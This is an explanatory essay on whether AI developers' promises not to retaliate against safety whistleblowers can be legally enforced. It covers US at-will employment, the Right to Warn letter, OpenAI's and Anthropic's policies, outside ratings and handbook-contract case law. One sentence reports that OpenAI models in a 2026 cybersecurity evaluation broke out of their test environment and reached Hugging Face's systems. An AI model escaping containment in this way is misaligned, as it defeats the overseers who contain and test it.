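# Can AI companies' promises not to retaliate against employees be made legally binding?

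## What retaliation is, and what makes a protection binding

In employment law, retaliation means punishing a worker for raising a concern. Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, promise in their policies not to retaliate against employees who report safety problems. Because a company writes such a policy for itself, employees may be unable to enforce even a sincere promise. Whether they can depends mostly on US employment law, since most of these companies have their headquarters in California. US law starts from the rule that a private employer may dismiss someone without giving a reason.

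### Retaliation and whistleblowing

Retaliation includes more than dismissal. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency that enforces a number of whistleblower laws, defines an "adverse action" in *Know Your Rights* as one that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. Leaving someone out of important meetings can be enough. OSHA also lists demotion, denial of promotion or benefits, threats, and blacklisting, which means warning other employers not to hire someone. An AI company can also retaliate by taking away equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign away their right to criticise it or lose their equity, as Bullock and Arnold recount in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025).

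The word "because" in the definition matters, since an employer accused of retaliation will usually give another reason for its actions. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it cited mishandling of sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

A whistleblower, in the everyday sense, is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger at work. The US government's guidance for employers, *Whistleblower protections*, covers conditions that the worker believes to be "unsafe or illegal". *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of recipient for such reports. An engineer who learns that her company skipped a safety test might tell her manager or the board, which is internal whistleblowing. She might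 tell a regulator or another public authority. Or she might tell the public, which includes the press and anyone else outside the company and the government. Researchers at independent safety organisations therefore count as the public, which matters because AI companies invite such organisations to examine their systems.

A protected disclosure is a report that a law or contract shields from retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. For example, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a legal research institute, California's general whistleblower statute (section 1102.5 of its Labor Code) covers employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company. The protection LawAI describes does not cover an employee who sends the same facts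 to a newspaper. State whistleblower laws typically require only reasonable cause to believe the allegation, as Wilson and colleagues explain, so an employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected.

### At-will employment

These protections matter because the default rule in the United States is at-will employment, under which either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. Section 2922 of the California Labor Code (2024) applies the rule to any job without a specified term, and USAGov's *Termination guidance for employers* confirms that every state except Montana allows it. Since 1987, Montana has required good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. Most other countries also require cause, according to an undated guide by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL).

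Whether a dismissed employee has a legal claim depends on whether a statute, court-made doctrine or contract forbids the employer's reason for dismissing her. An engineer fired for telling her manager that the new office layout is ugly has no claim, because no law forbids firing people for their opinions about office layout. An engineer fired for refusing to forge a safety certificate does have one, because an employer may not fire someone for refusing to break the law. An engineer at an AI developer who is fired for telling her manager that the company is about to release a dangerous model could be in either position, depending on whether a statute, doctrine or contract covers that warning.

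Employers and employees can agree to terms other than at-will employment, such as a fixed term or dismissal only for cause, though NCSL notes that US companies typically negotiate individual agreements only with senior people. Besides dismissing an employee, an at-will employer can generally change the terms of her job, including pay and benefits, without notice. The employer may therefore be free to rewrite a company policy that she relies on.

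### Four tests of a binding protection

A protection against retaliation fully binds a company if it passes four tests, which are a working list and not a legal doctrine.

1. The duty test: the protection states what the company must do or must not do, clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the company complied.
2. The enforcer test: some person or body, such as the injured employee or a public authority, has a right to hold the company to that duty.
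3. The withdrawal test: the company cannot cancel or rewrite the protection on its own.
4. The outside-remedy test: someone outside the company decides the dispute and can order a remedy.

According to LawAI, whistleblowers usually seek a remedy under US law by suing or by filing a complaint with a government agency, and the remedy is often money or getting their job back.

A promise can pass one of these tests and fail others, as an invented example shows. An AI developer posts this sentence on its website: "We will not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise anyone who reports a safety concern in good faith." That passes the duty test, even if people could argue over "good faith". But the company adds that the policy creates no contract, that the company may amend it at any time, and that the head of the legal department has the final decision on complaints. The first two terms are commonly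 available to employers, and NCSL describes both. The disclaimer will make it hard for an employee to show that the policy gives her any right to enforce. The promise fails the withdrawal test because the company can amend it, and the final decision on complaints rests with someone inside the company.

If the developer moves the same sentence into a signed employment agreement, drops the disclaimer, and bars either side from changing the text without the other's signature, the promise passes the duty, enforcer and withdrawal tests. But if the agreement still makes the head of legal the final judge of complaints, and a court respects that term, nobody independent will rule on the employee's claim. Without that term, a court can hear her claim and award compensation. The developer might prefer to send disputes to a private arbitrator. This would pass the outside-remedy test if the arbitrator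 can order a remedy, but the public might never learn of the case.

The wording of the original sentence hardly changed through any of this, but the document around it did, so a reader cannot judge a promise of non-retaliation from the promise alone. The four tests measure how binding a protection is, not how much it covers. A promise that covered only reports to an internal hotline could pass all four and still leave an employee who wrote to a regulator unprotected.

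### Dangers that break no law

A company cannot repeal a whistleblower statute, and most federal ones let workers go to an agency or a court. But no general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated industry by industry, covering railways, food, aviation, nuclear power and others, but not AI. The law that matters most to employees at frontier AI companies is therefore California Labor Code section 1102.5, which covers only reports of legal violations.

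Many of the harms that AI researchers fear may not involve breaking any law, at least until the harm occurs. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that users can, with a little effort, bypass the safeguards and get very effective help in making biological weapons. Section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who warns the government about this unless the release violates some law or regulation.

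Bullock and Arnold consider a less clear-cut case. A company under competitive pressure finds that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. It adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee reports the results in confidence to an appropriate government agency, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold think a creative prosecutor might find a charge against the company after a disaster, because some US criminal laws are very broad. Before a disaster, they think it is highly uncertain whether the company has done anything illegal, and they doubt the employee would have any legal recourse. They wrote before California passed SB 53, which protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but its damage threshold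 is $1 billion, far above the tens of millions in their example.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body beforehand.

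Other legal protections also tend to depend on a violation of law. Courts in most states recognise a "public policy" exception to at-will employment, which bars employers from firing someone for a reason that violates established public policy. LawAI is fairly hopeful about this exception and says that whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety. Wilson and colleagues are less hopeful, because courts have required the whistleblower to point to a specific statutory violation. Even if LawAI is right, an employee has to decide whether to speak without knowing how a court will rule. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law.

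Securities law offers a workaround when a company breaks its public safety commitments, because an employee can argue that the company misled investors. OpenAI whistleblowers made this kind of argument to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024. Wilson and colleagues point out that, by this logic, employees of a company that had made no public promises would have nothing to report, however dangerous its models were.

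Lawmakers have already written wider rules elsewhere. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, without having to identify a broken law, and railway workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions. A few states give private employees similar protection. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York, but LawAI finds nearly the same standard in the Illinois statute.

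The main argument against widening the rule is that it could expose secrets. LawAI warns that if the law shielded every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could acquire a rival's technical secrets by hiring the right employee, and a public warning about a dangerous capability might teach someone how to reproduce it. The usual answer is to protect only reports of substantial and specific dangers, made inside the company or to the government. That seems to meet the objection, but Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that it would probably leave both fears about highly speculative future harms and disclosures to the media unprotected. The first gap matters because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A federal bill along these lines was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections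 For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### The Right to Warn letter

Two years earlier, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies had published an open letter centred on this gap, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who were then at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

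The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections would not help because these focus on illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

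Since the law fell short, they asked the companies for promises. Each company would commit:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with an employee's vested economic benefits;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
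3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns with those same recipients and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property;
4. not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

On the last of these, the signatories conceded that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they said, employees should stay free to go to the public.

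A company that adopted all four of the letter's commitments would meet only one of the four tests, that of stating a duty. The commitments would not give employees a right to sue or prevent the company from changing its mind later. The independent organisation would receive reports, but the signatories did not ask for it to have the power to reinstate or compensate anyone. A company could add the missing parts by writing the commitments into employment contracts, but the signatories did not ask for this.

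OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and its spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline that had opened that April. Google did not respond to press enquiries, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Wilson and colleagues credit the letter with ending OpenAI's non-disparagement terms. That is unlikely because, according to AIWI's study, OpenAI had promised to drop them in May 2024, after press reports and before the letter appeared. OpenAI had also only made a promise, and Bullock and Arnold observe that the law that had let it propose such terms did not change, so other frontier companies could still propose similar ones.

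## What AI companies promise in their own policies

When the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024, no frontier AI company had published its internal whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published one that October, soon after the public row over its exit agreements, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of it was public relations. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced that three-page document with a thirteen-page one. Anthropic had published a narrower policy the month before. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular rating of nine leading AI developers, found no other public whistleblowing policy among them as of 3 June 2026.

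### OpenAI's current policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, agents, outside staff and anyone else who provides services to the company. It includes former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, along with job applicants, shareholders and others whom EU law protects. This limit matters because companies can still punish people who have left, for instance through their equity.

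OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of concern. "Misconduct" means conduct that breaks the law or OpenAI's policies, or endangers health and safety at work. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society". The examples include weak safeguards against known misuse, new risks from a model's capabilities, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. An AI Safety Concern doesn't have to involve a broken law, so the policy would cover the tester in LawAI's bioweapons example even if section 1102.5 did not.

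OpenAI's central promise is that it "strictly prohibits Retaliation against anyone who raises concerns in good faith". The policy defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, and retaliation as any adverse action taken because someone used the policy or to discourage people from speaking up. Its examples include dismissal, demotion and a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. They do not mention equity, but "any adverse action" is probably broad enough to cover it. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and an employer that punished someone for raising concerns would likely describe the punishment that way.

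OpenAI employees are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first, and the ban on retaliation covers these reports. Outside authorities include Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and any other public body that enforces laws or is authorised to receive reports. OpenAI also points staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". Journalists and independent safety organisations do not count as authorities, and OpenAI lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct. The EU appendix mentions the media only to describe the limited circumstances in which EU law may protect a public disclosure. OpenAI has therefore not adopted the letter's fourth commitment, which would have protected employees who go public after other processes fail.

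The process depends on the kind of report. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. Investigators, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security, then collect documents, interview those involved and take their findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". OpenAI promises the reporter an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In retaliation cases, it may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

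A safety concern gets a lighter review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The Compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can escalate the matter to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that it is a business decision already in the right hands. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may therefore learn only that the right executives have considered the question. If her manager then demotes her for raising it, a complaint about the demotion would be investigated, because OpenAI classes retaliation as misconduct.

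OpenAI shares a reporter's name only with people who need to know it. Its Integrity Line, a hotline run by the Compliance team, accepts anonymous reports and lets OpenAI and the reporter exchange messages without revealing who the reporter is. In the EU, OpenAI must get the reporter's explicit consent before disclosing her identity beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. This consent rule doesn't cover employees elsewhere. The appendix also covers India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, mostly by naming local authorities and procedures. It has no entry for the United Kingdom.

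### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) defined AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies. An employee's worry about a lawful product launch counted as a concern about "business or policy decisions" and went to the team in charge of the subject. The newer policy adds a separate category for safety concerns, which may go to a board committee, and an express promise not to retaliate against people who report to the authorities. The 2024 policy had a general ban on retaliation and stated that OpenAI "does not prohibit" such reports. It also set no deadlines.

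Other protections became weaker. In 2024 OpenAI forbade its personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously, but the 2026 text contains no such ban. OpenAI instead assures staff that it cannot access the metadata and will respect requests for anonymity, which does not stop a manager from asking employees who made a report. OpenAI also dropped the statement that its protection applies "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated". The new reasonable-belief standard should still protect most honest mistakes, but investigators could decide that an honest employee's belief was unreasonable.

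AIWI, the whistleblower support organisation, had compared the 2024 policy with the EU's whistleblowing directive and with best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Outside lawyers and scholars reviewed the work. In its preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. The recommendations may not have caused the changes, since OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when they arrived. The remaining gaps AIWI listed included the lack of an appeal, uncertainty about how independent the Compliance team is from lawyers and executives, and the absence of published data on how well the system works.

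### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's document covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for managing the risks of powerful models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic handles other misconduct, including other violations of law, under policies it has not published. Anthropic also describes an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions, but the anonymous channel is specifically for RSP violations.

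Employees can file reports, anonymously if they choose, on a platform run by the compliance company NAVEX. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote, or to the company's president if the complaint is about the officer. Research partners also seem to have access, though AIWI was unsure how much the policy covers them. Anthropic commits to checking compliance with the policy through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews", and OpenAI's policy has no equivalent commitment. AIWI was generous to praise Anthropic for publishing without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure, because SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, was two weeks from taking effect.

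Anthropic's policy is tied to the RSP, which Anthropic can rewrite. If it removes a commitment, employees can no longer report it for breaking that commitment. The Future of Life Institute has already criticised Anthropic for retreating from its commitments to pause development in version 3.0 of the RSP. An employee who believed that Anthropic should pause anyway might have a serious safety concern but no noncompliance to report. OpenAI's broader definition would cover an equivalent concern even if OpenAI weakened its Preparedness Framework.

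Anthropic also states that it considers internal reports of RSP noncompliance to be legally protected from retaliation. AIWI could not determine the legal basis for this. An employee would want to know whether Anthropic is making her a promise or describing the law, which it could have wrong.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others

AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, academics and legal experts. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, sorts firms by how much they disclose. At level 0, a company reveals little more than that it has a policy. At level 1, it publishes the policy, and at level 2 it also publishes evidence of results, such as the number of reports and of retaliation complaints. AIWI placed no company at level 2. It argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy does not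 put a company at a competitive disadvantage, because the policy contains no trade secrets, and notes that firms such as Heineken and ASML already publish theirs.

Google's code of conduct is public and includes a no-retaliation clause, but the policies behind it are internal. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked Google DeepMind whether it had a public whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind said it did and linked to the code, but the institute recorded that the company had none. However, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that Google's transparency about its policy was an example of progress.

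Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to the people it covers, and it told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing another procedure for AI risks. Employees would be able to report breaches of Meta's AI safety framework, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. The reports would go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance function. Some of those officials could be responsible for the decision being reported.

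Elon Musk's xAI promises the least protection of the American companies. In the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 survey, it said that its unpublished policy covers violations of law and regulation, but it did not tick the options for safety concerns or breaches of its own safety framework. An xAI engineer who sees a danger that breaks no law is therefore no better protected by the policy than by most statutes. Outside the United States, Alibaba has a no-retaliation clause in its code of ethics, and the French developer Mistral says it has a formal policy but has not published it. The Future of Life Institute found no public policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

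### How outsiders rate the policies

For its July 2026 edition, the institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It drew most of them from an international standard (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU directive, and added some about AI. A company scored zero wherever the institute had no information. These are the averages for the five American developers:

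| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero.

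The small gaps between the top three companies mean little. Google's score rests on its survey answers, which outsiders cannot check against its policies. AIWI cites a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three. Some of OpenAI's marks also don't seem to match its 2026 policy. The institute gave it zero for anonymous two-way communication, which the policy plainly describes, and full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI could not find there.

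Survey answers can also make a company's policy look more protective than it is. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies protect disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most protective answer, then added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 on the criterion for disclosure to the media.

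A company can have a good policy and still behave badly, and the institute rates the two separately. Its reviewers called Meta's scores for policy quality reasonable but thought Meta had undermined them by suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

### Whether employees use and trust the channels

There is little evidence from inside AI companies. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and reports that a "large share" did not know of or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. AIWI gives no sample size for the interviews or for an accompanying anonymous survey, so readers can't tell how common the problem is. One respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".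 At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing.

Research on other industries gives some reason to think that hotlines do good. In a 2020 study, Stubben and Welch examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may attract more reports. Still, it suggests that frequent use of a hotline is not a sign of a badly behaved company, and that a board should worry if nobody uses its hotline. The finding does not show what happened to the people who made the reports.

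The figures look worse for employees who report internally first. AIWI reports that 75% of people with successful SEC cases in 2021 had first raised the matter internally, and that internal-first reporters account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. These figures describe different groups, so comparing them is too rough a way to measure the risk. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of those who did not. But the 75% covers only the few whistleblowers whose information led to an award, and the true share of employees who start internally could be much higher. There is still good reason to believe the risk is real, because an employer cannot easily punish someone for a confidential SEC report it doesn't know about.

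The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports. AIWI does not go that far, but recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious.

### The case for company policies

Companies nonetheless have good arguments for handling concerns themselves. The best is that a company's policy can cover more concerns than the law does. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern covers most of the lawful dangers that US whistleblower statutes miss, and a company can write such a definition without waiting for a legislature. A policy like OpenAI's would have forbidden the firing in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, even if nobody had broken a law.

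Internal channels are also faster than courts. A report to Compliance on Monday could delay a launch on Friday, whereas a court usually hears about a dismissal long after the model is in use. OpenAI adds that evaluating a safety concern takes a lot of context, which colleagues on the project already have.

OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, and justifies its confidentiality agreements partly by the importance of its technology to US national security. The full results of a dangerous-capability test would be risky to publish, but an engineer can show them to an internal reviewer.

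These arguments for internal channels seem right, but they do not explain why the company should also make the final decision on whether it retaliated. The answer usually depends on who knew of the report and why a manager acted, which an arbitrator or judge can examine without publishing the test results. OpenAI could give employees a right to sue and still keep its Compliance team, deadlines and confidentiality rules.

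### The policies under the four tests

The four tests measure whether an employee could enforce a policy, whether the company could withdraw it, and what a victim of retaliation would receive. None of the institute's 29 criteria measures any of these.

OpenAI's policy passes the duty test because it explicitly bans retaliation and defines it in detail, although the exception for performance management could be disputed. Anthropic has also committed not to retaliate, but its commitment covers a narrower subject.

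The enforcer test is harder to meet. The only penalty in OpenAI's policy is for the person who retaliates, whose conduct "may result in discipline, up to and including termination". Only OpenAI can impose that penalty, and the word "may" lets the company choose not to. The policy gives the employee who suffers retaliation no legal claim of their own.

OpenAI's policy has no clause about withdrawal or amendment, and nothing in it requires OpenAI to consult or notify employees before changing it. The 2026 rewrite dropped the 2024 version's ban on unmasking anonymous reporters. Its contents page lists a revision history, but the published document does not include one, so a reader without a copy of the 2024 version could not discover this change.

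OpenAI's policy fails the outside-remedy test most clearly. OpenAI's staff investigate, its managers decide the outcome, and the policy provides no appeal. The board's Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations, but it is still part of the company. The policy also doesn't mention back pay, reinstatement or the return of lost equity. OpenAI is typical in this. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies set out concrete remedies for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered the question, and none ticked that option. No company ticked it in the 2026 survey either.

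It is unclear whether OpenAI's policy is a contract, because the text neither claims to create legal rights nor disclaims them. AIWI lists a clear statement of individually enforceable rights among its examples of what a level 1 policy should contain, yet it put OpenAI at level 1 without one. In its later assessment, AIWI counted the omission as a gap and warned that the at-will disclaimers standard across US technology companies typically preserve management's full discretion. These disclaimers usually appear in offer letters and employee handbooks, so an OpenAI employee has to read the policy alongside hers to know whether the promise binds the company.

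## When a company policy counts as a contract

In many states, an employer's own written policy can become part of its contract with employees, even if the policy never uses the word "contract" and nobody signs it. An employee can then sue if the employer breaks the policy. Courts developed these rules in cases against employers such as a telephone company, an engineering firm and a health insurer. None of the cases below involved an AI company, so applying them to one is a prediction.

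The argument that a published non-retaliation policy already binds the company has four premises:

1. The company made a definite promise not to retaliate.
2. It communicated the promise to its staff.
3. Employees accepted the promise by continuing to work.
4. The company broke the promise by dismissing someone for raising a concern.

Lawyers call this a unilateral contract, because only one side makes a promise and the other accepts it by doing something. It is usually also an implied contract, meaning a court infers the agreement from what the parties did.

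### Continued work as acceptance

California's courts accept the third premise, even though an employee who keeps doing her job seems to give nothing extra in return for the promise. The leading case began with an internal report.

In January 1983 Daniel Foley, a branch manager at Interactive Data, told a vice president that the FBI was investigating Foley's new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer. The vice president allegedly told him to forget what he had heard. In March the company made Foley, who had worked there for nearly seven years, choose between resigning and being fired. According to his complaint, the company's officers had repeatedly assured him that his job was secure, and its written "Termination Guidelines" listed the grounds for dismissal and seven steps the company had to take before dismissing someone.

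In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a jury may infer a promise of job security from the employer's policies, its assurances, the employee's length of service and the customs of the industry. The court rejected Interactive Data's argument that the promise must be express and that the employee must give something beyond ordinary work in return. An employee can work in exchange for both wages and a promise about dismissal. The court cited an Illinois decision that listed 25 jurisdictions where handbooks could bind employers.

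The court dismissed Foley's separate claim that firing him violated public policy, because it thought his warning served only the company's private interest. His contract claim survived because it did not depend on the public importance of what he reported. This is encouraging for an AI company employee whose concern involves no broken law. However, Foley claimed that the company had agreed to dismiss him only for good cause, and the ruling only let him try to prove it.

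### What counts as a definite promise

Other well-known cases in which handbooks bound employers also concerned job security. In *Toussaint v. Blue Cross* (1980), the Michigan Supreme Court enforced a health insurer's policy of dismissing employees only for just cause. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a drug company's personnel manual could bind the company in the same way.

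A promise not to retaliate is narrower and more exact, because it rules out only one reason for dismissal, so it should be easier to enforce. In a decision that *Foley* quotes, Washington State's highest court enforces "promises of specific treatment in specific situations" if they induce employees to stay. A promise not to fire someone for reporting a danger fits that description well.

California law also allows an employee to enforce a single policy provision without proving a general promise of job security. John Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering company, for more than 20 years when it closed his unit and laid him off. In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the California Supreme Court found no evidence of a broad agreement to dismiss him only for good cause, but it thought a jury could find that particular rules in Bechtel's written policies had become terms of his employment.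 Bechtel had distributed its formal policies to staff, which supported that finding. Its layoff guidelines were a closer case because they had gone mainly to supervisors, but the court thought their length, formality and detail might be enough.

New York is stricter. An employee there must show that an express written policy limited the company's right to dismiss, and that he relied on it to his detriment in accepting the job. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, set this rule in *Weiner v. McGraw-Hill, Inc* (1982), reversing a 1981 decision by the Appellate Division. The 1981 decision, also called *Weiner v. McGraw-Hill, Inc*, records that the publisher's handbook limited dismissal to "just and sufficient cause". Weiner said he had left another job because of this assurance. He had also signed an application that referred to the handbook, turned down other offers, and been told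 to follow the handbook strictly when dismissing others. Few employees could match that evidence. In *McPherson v. US Clearing Corp* (1995), the Appellate Division rejected a claim because the employee could find a promise in the manual only by inference.

A New York employee also has to identify the promise. As the New York courts recounted in *Sullivan v Harnisch*, Harnisch, the head of the investment firm Peconic, sold some of his own shares in a company without clearing the sale with Sullivan, the firm's chief compliance officer, or notifying clients who held the same stock. Sullivan said that Peconic fired him for looking into the trades, in breach of a policy against such retaliation. But he never identified the policy, according to vLex's *New York's Highest Court Re-Affirms At-Will Employment Rule*. He inferred that one existed from the firm's code of ethics and its duties under securities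 law. A trial court let the claim proceed, but the state's highest court ruled against him in 2012.

### Disclaimers

Anthony Lobosco had worked for the telephone company NYNEX for 27 years when, in 1995, it gave all employees a code of conduct about 50 pages long. In the code, NYNEX told them to report suspected wrongdoing and promised them "protection against any form of reprisal" for doing so. On the facing page, it stated that the code was not a contract, created no contractual rights and could change without notice.

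The next year, Lobosco was preparing to testify for NYNEX in a lawsuit. By his account, the company's lawyers pressed him to give testimony he did not believe, and he told them a colleague had concealed relevant documents. NYNEX fired him that August, saying he had failed to report contacts with the other side.

The trial court let his contract claim continue because it thought the specific promise overrode the general disclaimer. The Appellate Division dismissed the claim for lack of evidence that he had relied on the promise. The New York Court of Appeals, in *Lobosco v. NY Tel. Co./Nynex* (2001), also ruled against him, but because the disclaimer had prevented any contract from forming. It called the promise "nebulous" and reasoned that an employee who relies on one part of a code must accept the disclaimer too. Otherwise, any employer that wrote down its policies would risk a lawsuit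 whenever an employee claimed to have relied on one.

Other employees have lost similar claims. Pospis Law, in *Employer Handbook Did Not Create Contractual Rights* (2013), describes a woman who said the fabric store chain Jo-Ann had fired her for reporting two colleagues' breaches of its code of conduct. A federal court applying New York law rejected her contract claim without a trial. The New York courts also rejected a claim by a YMCA worker who had alleged breaches of fire and building codes, because his handbook contained an explicit disclaimer.

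California gives disclaimers less weight. In *Guz*, Bechtel had told employees that they had no agreements "guaranteeing continuous service" and that it could dismiss them at its option. The California Supreme Court treated this as evidence for a jury to consider along with the rest. An employer might decline to guarantee anyone a job and still agree to follow its own rules when dismissing people. The court also agreed that employers should not use disclaimers to go back, at a whim, on promises they meant employees to rely on. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide, cites a case in which a Salvation Army employee kept a judgment for breach of an implied contract even though several handbooks had stated that employment was at will.

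Still, the California court warned that a sufficiently clear and prominent disclaimer could decide the case for the employer. NYNEX's disclaimer was much clearer than Bechtel's, because it denied that the code created contractual rights "of any kind", so Lobosco might well have lost in California too. New Jersey courts also consider how clear and prominent a disclaimer is, and Del Rossi, in *Check Your Employment At-Will Disclaimers*, warns employers there to check their codes of conduct as well as their handbooks.

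The New York court reasonably worried that companies would stop writing policies if every policy could lead to a lawsuit. But its solution seems too generous to employers. A company that invites reports by promising not to retaliate gets information it might not otherwise have received. Under *Lobosco*, it can benefit from that information and then argue that no employee was entitled to rely on the promise.

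### Signed at-will clauses

Signing an at-will agreement makes an employee's case much harder, even in California. Most of the state's decisions collected in *Guz* hold that an express at-will term in a signed agreement defeats any implied understanding to the contrary. The employee in the California Supreme Court's *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide* accepted that rule, argued only that the letter he had signed was unclear, and lost.

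A signed clause may not cover every kind of retaliation. If it covers only termination, a demoted employee can argue that the clause does not conflict with the company's promise not to demote people for raising concerns. In a 1995 case against Pacific Gas & Electric, California's highest court enforced a promise not to demote employees without good cause. A company can extend the clause to demotions by also reserving the right to change an employee's duties and pay.

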